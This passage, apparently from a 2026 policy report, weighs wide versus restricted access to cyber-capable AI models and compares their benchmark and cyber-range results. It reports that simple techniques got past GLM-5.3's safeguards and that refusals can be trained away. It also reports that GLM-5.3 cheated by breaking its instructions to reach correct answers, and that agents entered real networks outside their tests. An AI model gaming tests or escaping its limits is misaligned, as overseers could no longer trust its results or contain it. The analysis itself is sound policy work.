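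Mozilla's claim is most plausible for a single version of a well-designed program that paid staff maintain. But developers keep writing new code, and R Street accepts that new flaws will keep appearing. Security professionals interviewed for *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) expected to be finding and patching holes "forever". Wide access could still be the better policy if defenders fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to find, and do so before attackers can use them.

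### Wide access with monitoring

Saxe favors making the strongest cyber capabilities widely available through models that developers run on their own servers, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on these models because the developers' security teams would catch and block them. Honest users have less reason to mind being watched, so wide access would help them more than attackers.

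Saxe's plan is closer to OpenAI's access tiers than the title of his essay suggests. Both include monitoring, but OpenAI vets users before giving them the riskier capabilities, while Saxe would give people those capabilities straight away and deal with abuse afterwards. An attacker who needs only one working exploit could get it before anyone noticed.

Monitoring also doesn't deter every attacker. Saxe himself cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as evidence that attackers have mostly used AI to improve existing methods, such as phishing. The developers learn some of this by monitoring their own customers, so some attackers evidently use hosted models despite the risk of being caught.

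### The case for open weights

Some supporters also want developers to publish the weights of strong models, partly for privacy. People investigating a break-in handle passwords, customer records and the attacker's code, and with an open-weight model they can keep all of it on their own machines.

Hugging Face needed a model for forensic analysis in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Aspen Digital, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response. But the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days, so an organisation would need approval before an attack to benefit in time.

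Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, drew a similar lesson in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company argued that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

Open weights also free users from depending on one supplier or government. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The June export order, which left Anthropic's customers and allied countries without two models overnight, couldn't have disabled downloaded copies. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, also requires the weights.

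The technology industry mostly supports open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by 3 August. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

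The letter opposes restrictions on open weights but doesn't commit anyone to publishing a particular model. OpenAI signed it after the initial group, as Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and still keeps its strongest models closed. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights, since Nvidia sells chips and cloud companies rent computers to people who run their own models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest and didn't sign.

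Another argument for openness is that more people can find and fix a model's faults. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) quotes the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This applies well to the software that runs a model but less well to the weights, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading billions of numbers as they might by reading source code. But researchers can test and retrain an open model more freely than a closed one.

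Saxe wants American open-weight models mainly so that companies in democracies don't come to depend on Chinese ones. If American developers don't offer good open-weight models, he expects these companies to let Chinese models run commands on their servers. He accepts that American open weights would also help attackers work unseen, but thinks dependence on China is much more dangerous. His argument is strongest for models that are good at ordinary office work and programming, and weaker for models with exceptional hacking skills, which few of those companies need.

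### Why release is hard to reverse

Publishing a model, unlike delaying it, can't be undone. AISI therefore says that releasing a highly cyber-capable open-weight model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The July letter's signatories also accept that the original developer loses control of the model and that modified copies are hard to trace.

The Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques still got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

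Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the result isn't surprising. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so even much better safeguards might not have lasted. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Dario Amodei answered the open letter in late July in a statement published by Anthropic. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, because criminals who would misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

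Amodei also denied that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The example shows that wide access isn't always safer, but it doesn't settle which side gains more in hacking, where a developer can sometimes write and send out a patch within hours.

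Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. By then, GLM-5.3, which was about as capable as Mythos, had been out for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of serious new harm.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" followed, including flaws in the programming platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs. Two months is too short a time to settle whether he was right, and the disclosures don't prove him wrong, because defenders with restricted models also find flaws and a disclosed flaw isn't the same as a successful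 attack.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

Some security practitioners think the dispute over access gets too much attention. Most of the weaknesses on Saxe's list of things to fix are old-fashioned, such as administrators' login pages left open to the internet, accounts protected only by a password, software with known flaws, and networks with no internal barriers. Fixing them makes an organisation harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses.

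Johnson (2026) spoke to several people with similar views for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies can monitor AI agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when they should be securing their systems.

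Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's NCSC, rejected Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police.

These experts were mainly discussing AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, and the developers control the systems those agents run on. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, similarly blames the recent failures in AI tests on badly built test environments, a problem that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. An attacker who runs a model on a private server won't limit its permissions or monitor it. Against such attackers, the practitioners' case depends on the victims' own controls.

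Those controls can limit the damage even from a zero-day. An attacker who breaks into a web server through an unknown flaw may find that the payroll system is on a separate network and requires another login. But many organisations don't have these protections. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that poorly defended hospitals, ports and utilities have got by partly because human attackers were scarce. AI could make it practical to attack targets that weren't worth a skilled person's time before. That makes basic defence more urgent, but it also makes it risky to rely on organisations that have neglected it for years.

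### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A defender has to fix every flaw that could let an attacker in, because the attacker needs only one. Better tools help defenders find more of these flaws, but they don't help much if the fixes arrive too late.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from those fixes and built attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could read files on a user's computer and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to load a web page.

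This complicates the case for wide access, because every fix that defenders publish also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. Mozilla could reduce the problem by shipping updates sooner after publishing the code. Lambert also pointed out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, because a real attacker would have to get people to visit the page.

Updates take time for good reasons. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that developers have to test whether a patch conflicts with other software, and the people who run the systems then test it again and choose a time when they can tolerate an interruption. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Finding flaws faster doesn't remove any of this work.

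More access could even add to open-source maintainers' workload. Several asked Anthropic to report flaws to them more slowly, according to Aspen Digital, and by late May maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws the company had reported. Those reports came from a restricted model. If everyone had it, a volunteer might receive the same report from dozens of strangers, along with many incorrect ones. But restricting models doesn't give maintainers more time once attackers have caught up, and a maintainer with a good model can use it to sort reports and write patches.

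### Public money and practical help

Ferren proposes a larger role for the government. It would help pay for access, coordinate the work of rival developers, and set benchmarks for AI security tools so that buyers can compare their verified performance. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that AI companies gain good publicity and safer software from helping defenders, but that it isn't their job to secure the whole country.

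Ee and Kraprayoon think restricted access can provide valuable time, which governments should use to prepare the defenders who need the most help. They propose a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. Officials would decide which services to protect first, pay for tools suited to those services, and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems, with simulated hospitals to test it on.

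Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with worked examples and training. Many defenders have never looked for vulnerabilities and can't tell whether a model's report is right. Aspen Digital warns that such a programme would deliver "noise without signal" without people to check the results.

Defenders could also benefit from frontier models even if they don't use them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that experts use the strongest models to find flaws and help write patches, and make the general-purpose patches open source. A small water company would still have to install the patches, but it wouldn't need staff who could use Mythos or approval to use it.

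## How large the advance in cyber capability is

The case for withholding Mythos Preview depends on how much better it was than the models anyone could already use in April. If the difference was small, Anthropic kept a useful tool from thousands of defenders and denied attackers very little. A large advance would make the restriction, as well as government reviews and recalls, easier to justify.

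Most of the public evidence comes from tests in which a model attacks a system built or chosen for the purpose. These tests simplify real hacking, and several have become too easy within months.

### Short challenges and simulated networks

AISI tests models on short tasks that require breaking into a small target system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It sorts the tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Expert tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 percent of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

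Each challenge tests one skill. To test a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking over every part of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at this range, with up to 100 million tokens each. The model finished the range in three of them, and no model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

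The rise from 16 steps to 22 and the rise from no complete attacks to three reflect the same improvement, though the first sounds smaller. In a long chain of steps, a little more reliability at each one greatly raises the chance of finishing. A model with a 96 percent chance of success at each of 32 steps would finish about 27 percent of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 72 percent. This is only a rough guide, because real models can retry a step. But an attacker usually needs to finish the whole chain, so a modest gain in skill can make a big practical difference.

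AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

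OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, luck alone could account for the difference. Mythos Preview was the only model to have finished Cooling Tower, which is slightly better evidence that it was ahead.

Project Glasswing's partners received the newer version, so AISI's first results understated the capability of the model the partners were using. A government that reviews an early version before release could also underestimate the released model.

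Meanwhile, AISI's short challenges had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Only six of the tasks in the set it uses to track progress would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Both models beat the trend AISI had fitted to earlier models, but AISI couldn't measure by how much with these tasks.

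Both ranges were also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model started with access to the network, and AISI had planted a route for it to find. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the ranges lacked the usual defensive software, so the model faced no consequences for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

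### Months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the advance in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's challenges and ranges, into one index, so that models could be compared even if they took different tests. It then drew a straight line through the best models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was above the line.

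Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the earlier pace, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November instead of April.

That is a substantial advance, though the lower end of the interval is only three months. The two models' intervals overlap, so the index provides stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than evidence that it was far better than GPT-5.5.

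The result depends heavily on a few tests. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from AISI's ranges and three benchmarks about writing exploits:

- ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw, and its score depends on how much control over the browser it gains.
- ExploitGym uses 898 real flaws in V8, Linux and other programs. The model has to run code of its own choosing on the target, with the standard protections switched off.
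- SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created, uses 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves have robbed in the past. The model has to find and exploit the flaw in each one.

Not every flaw in ExploitGym allows an attacker to run code, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score, based on an estimate from the benchmark's creators. It found that any ceiling of 50 percent or more gave similar results. A larger limitation is that only one of the benchmarks is explicitly about defence. The index therefore mainly measures how well models attack, and a high score doesn't show how much a model would help a security team.

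Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos Preview on many tests. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used old benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Some sceptics had pointed out the similar results, and also that GPT-5.5's release hadn't led to a catastrophe.

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about how people use the models as well as what the models can do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None exploited a new kind of weakness. The NCSC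 attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Such attacks are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the strongest models and no safeguards.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, two skills that people often conflate when they call a model good at hacking. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program can write more data than its assigned memory will hold. Exploiting that flaw means working out exactly what data to send so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's code.

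An attacker has to exploit a flaw, whether the attacker found it or someone else published it. A defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it. A big advance in exploitation is therefore a better reason to restrict a model than a big advance in finding flaws.

The evidence for a large advance is much stronger for exploitation. Besides the index, Epoch AI cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview often managed to run any code it chose on the target, while earlier models rarely did. Mythos Preview often succeeded even with very little information about the flaw.

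Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already nearly mastered. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported far more serious vulnerabilities in April and May, but they also had Anthropic's credits to pay for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. It was describing several models, including OpenAI's, so its experience doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better than the others.

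The results were less impressive for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in its code, but four were false and the other was low-severity. The project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had.

The curl result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview can find flaws in any program that other models miss. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before, so perhaps there was little left to find. A neglected program used by hospitals would be a fairer test of how much damage a new model could do. The curl result also doesn't show whether the model can exploit flaws, because nobody asked it to attack anything.

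Aisle, the start-up whose FreeBSD test R Street cites, reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Keeping an expensive model from attackers seems less useful if cheap ones can do this, though the models in the FreeBSD test didn't have to search for the flaw.

An attacker could try to get round this by having a cheap model check every part of a program in turn. Whether that works depends on how often the model raises a false alarm. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5 percent of the functions would report about 500 problems that don't exist, and somebody would have to check them all. Aisle's result would weaken Anthropic's case much more if the small models had also correctly passed over thousands of harmless functions.

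Skill at exploitation helps a model avoid false alarms, because it can check a flaw it reports by writing a working exploit. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Four out of five of its reports on curl were false, which seems to count against this, but curl's maintainers said there weren't many false positives, and the internet company Cloudflare said the same about its own trial.

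A later Claude model shows that the two skills can develop separately. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, a general model it hadn't specifically trained for hacking, had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it relaxed the rules on vulnerabilities in source code. The model's filters are now looser for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which is roughly the distinction in Epoch AI's analysis.

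### Models released since July

The pace has not slowed since Epoch AI's analysis. Anthropic's models improved steadily, though Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. OpenAI made a bigger jump that month with GPT-6 Astra.

The security company Irregular tests models for several developers. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, consists of long attacks that a model must plan and carry out from start to finish. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores for different developers' models were comparable. The later OpenAI scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

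| Model | Average success rate on CyScenarioBench | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to Mythos Preview, which gives some support to the officials who reportedly held Sol back in June for its "Mythos-like" capability. The table also makes April's advance look less exceptional, because Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.8 by about 13 percentage points, while GPT-6 Astra beat Mythos 5 by 22 in September. Anyone who thinks the April advance justified withholding a model has at least as much reason to worry about September's.

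Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. The model completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the challenges Irregular had rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model completed any challenges in the top category, Elite. The ratings were Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they were not very accurate, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

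GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, could let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it and read its data. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which limits what a web page can do to the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

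These discoveries are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because the flaws were in products that people use and nobody had told the model where to look. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, which was about to sell the model, but a developer has little obvious reason to want a tester to exaggerate its product's dangers. Irregular also reported that the model had no success against fully hardened targets and was no better than its predecessor at evading detection (52 percent compared with 51).

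OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, the highest on its scale, means that the model's skills work "across many well-protected systems", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This description is compatible with Irregular's finding if "well-protected" covers systems that follow ordinary good practice and "fully hardened" means only the few with the best defences, two standards that most hospitals and town councils don't meet.

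GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. On a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones during training, since people often publish detailed explanations of how to exploit a flaw once there is a patch. The lower score is the better guide to what the model could do with a flaw that has only just become public. Exploiting four in ten recent browser flaws would still be very useful to an attacker, though the 39.0 percent figure may include partial successes.

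The same article reports a score of 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. If OpenAI used the same flaws as the benchmark's creators, that is about two thirds of the highest score Epoch AI thought a model could achieve.

### The Zero Energy range

By autumn AISI had a much harder range ready, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes using it to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network that experts designed to be secure, with no deliberately planted route. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

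Two models beat the range the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

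GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The headline refers to the fastest attempt, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the median cost would deter few criminals who had the model without its safeguards.

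AISI was also struck that the models formed and tested ideas about where the network might be weak, and built or repaired their own tools. It hadn't seen this on its ranges before. A model that only repeated known techniques would be much less dangerous to an organisation that had already defended itself against them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of a "rapid advance" since April. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) goes further. The size of the step is hard to judge because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI also hasn't yet run Anthropic's or Google's models on the new range, so these results don't show whether OpenAI is ahead.

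A configuration mistake also made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models still had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start inside the network, so none of the three ranges tests how well a model can break in from outside.

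AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it should in a test of capability, so an ordinary customer of GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't get the same help. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. It had automated security controls, but again no people watching for intruders and responding. AISI nevertheless described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a more determined tester might have got better results from the models.

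### Tests against defended networks

The biggest gap in the evidence is how well the models perform against active defenders. A security team would have 15 hours to notice an attacker who takes that long to cross a network. GPT-6 Astra's unchanged score on Irregular's evasion tests suggests that a good team would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

A few tests have come closer to real conditions. The consultancy Booz Allen ran models against a defended network managed with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can use which computers. It scored the models using the network's logs, so a model couldn't get credit for merely claiming success. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos went from first access to full administrator control. Booz Allen had deliberately given the models no supporting software.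 Adding a cheap piece of software then eliminated the ranking, which suggests that the gap between a restricted model and an available one can depend heavily on the tools around them.

Over two weeks in the summer, AISI staff also used several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can find real weaknesses in a defended environment when its owners use them, though an intruder would have had less information and more reason to hide.

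During evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real networks that were not part of the tests. Martin wrote in a September article that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An organisation that leaves passwords exposed may be almost as vulnerable to last year's best model as to this year's.

Automated defence might change the results again. Alias Robotics, which sells such defences, worked with researchers at the University of Naples on cyber ranges where a defending AI closes off connections and changes the rules during the attack. Their paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the set-up.

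A more decisive trial would put the newest models, last year's models and the best open-weight ones on the same network, with the same tools and budget. A professional security team would defend the network without knowing when the attacks were coming. The testers would record how far each model got before the team noticed, and whether the team could then remove it. Human penetration testers with the same budget would provide a baseline. If the newest model did little better than an open-weight one, there would be much less reason to restrict it.

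AISI has said since April that it plans to test models against active monitoring and real-time response. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure breaking in and moving around separately.

Measuring how well models find flaws needs a separate trial, also with a fixed budget. Testers could give several models the same sum to search programs with serious flaws that the maintainers know about but haven't yet published. They would count the flaws each model found and the false reports people had to check. Such a trial could separate a model's skill from the money spent on it, which Epoch AI couldn't do for Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing's spending.

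## How long restrictions keep the capability scarce

Restricting a model protects defenders only while attackers have nothing as good. That protection ends when another developer builds an equally capable model or when the restriction fails.

Anthropic's lead over other American developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so attackers gained less from its release than one would expect from its test scores. Open-weight models are a bigger threat to scarcity because users can remove their safeguards. The usual measure of this threat is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that matches it.

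### AISI's estimate of the lag

For its July study, AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, then matched each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembled. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

The main test had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

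The open models did worse on long attacks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, and V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer.

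AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it had lost track of a long job. If the model had lost track, better supporting software might close some of the gap without a new model.

Even so, the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of an older model, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

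The open models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised.

| Closed model and its open-weight match | 100-million-token attempt at a range | Average short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned against using its result to predict when open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps.

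### Cheap models and repeated attempts

A cheaper model can be useful to an attacker before it matches the best one, because the attacker can afford to run it many times. In August, the security company XBOW found that mid-range models, including GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, could handle moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that with more time these models "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Previously, an open-weight model would have got lost in a long task, however often someone ran it.

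At AISI's prices, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 97 percent. But if the attack requires a step that the model can't do, all 71 attempts will fail, and V4-Pro's poor result on The Last Ones suggests that this is a real limit. On a defended network, each failed attempt also gives the security team another chance to notice the attack.

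How many vulnerabilities AI models find also depends on how people organise them. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared their discoveries found 266 and used about four times as many tokens. Anthropic ran the experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, so weaker models might not gain as much. But if they do, attackers could get much better results from models they have already downloaded.

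### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos

According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview in targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities in June, little more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This was the area where Mythos Preview's advantage had been least clear, so it was easier to match.

In July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. AISI and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. No model had finished it before Mythos Preview did in April.

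Kimi K3 was much less reliable, though. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Mythos Preview, the best model in April, had averaged 22 steps in AISI's test that month, and Opus 4.6, the best in February, had averaged 16. By this measure, Kimi K3 was closer to the February model.

Kimi K3's exploits were weaker still. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. The model was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the firm's hardest set of challenges.

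Z.ai's GLM-5.3 closed much of this gap within weeks. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. Anthropic found that the model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Anthropic has an interest in showing that a rival's model is dangerous, but government testers also saw a large advance. Fasano and colleagues noted that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

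Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model that cheats. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it caught the model breaking its instructions to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Testers therefore have to check how a model got an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

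The best evidence on whole attacks came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI found the two models comparable and said no open-weight model had reached this level before.

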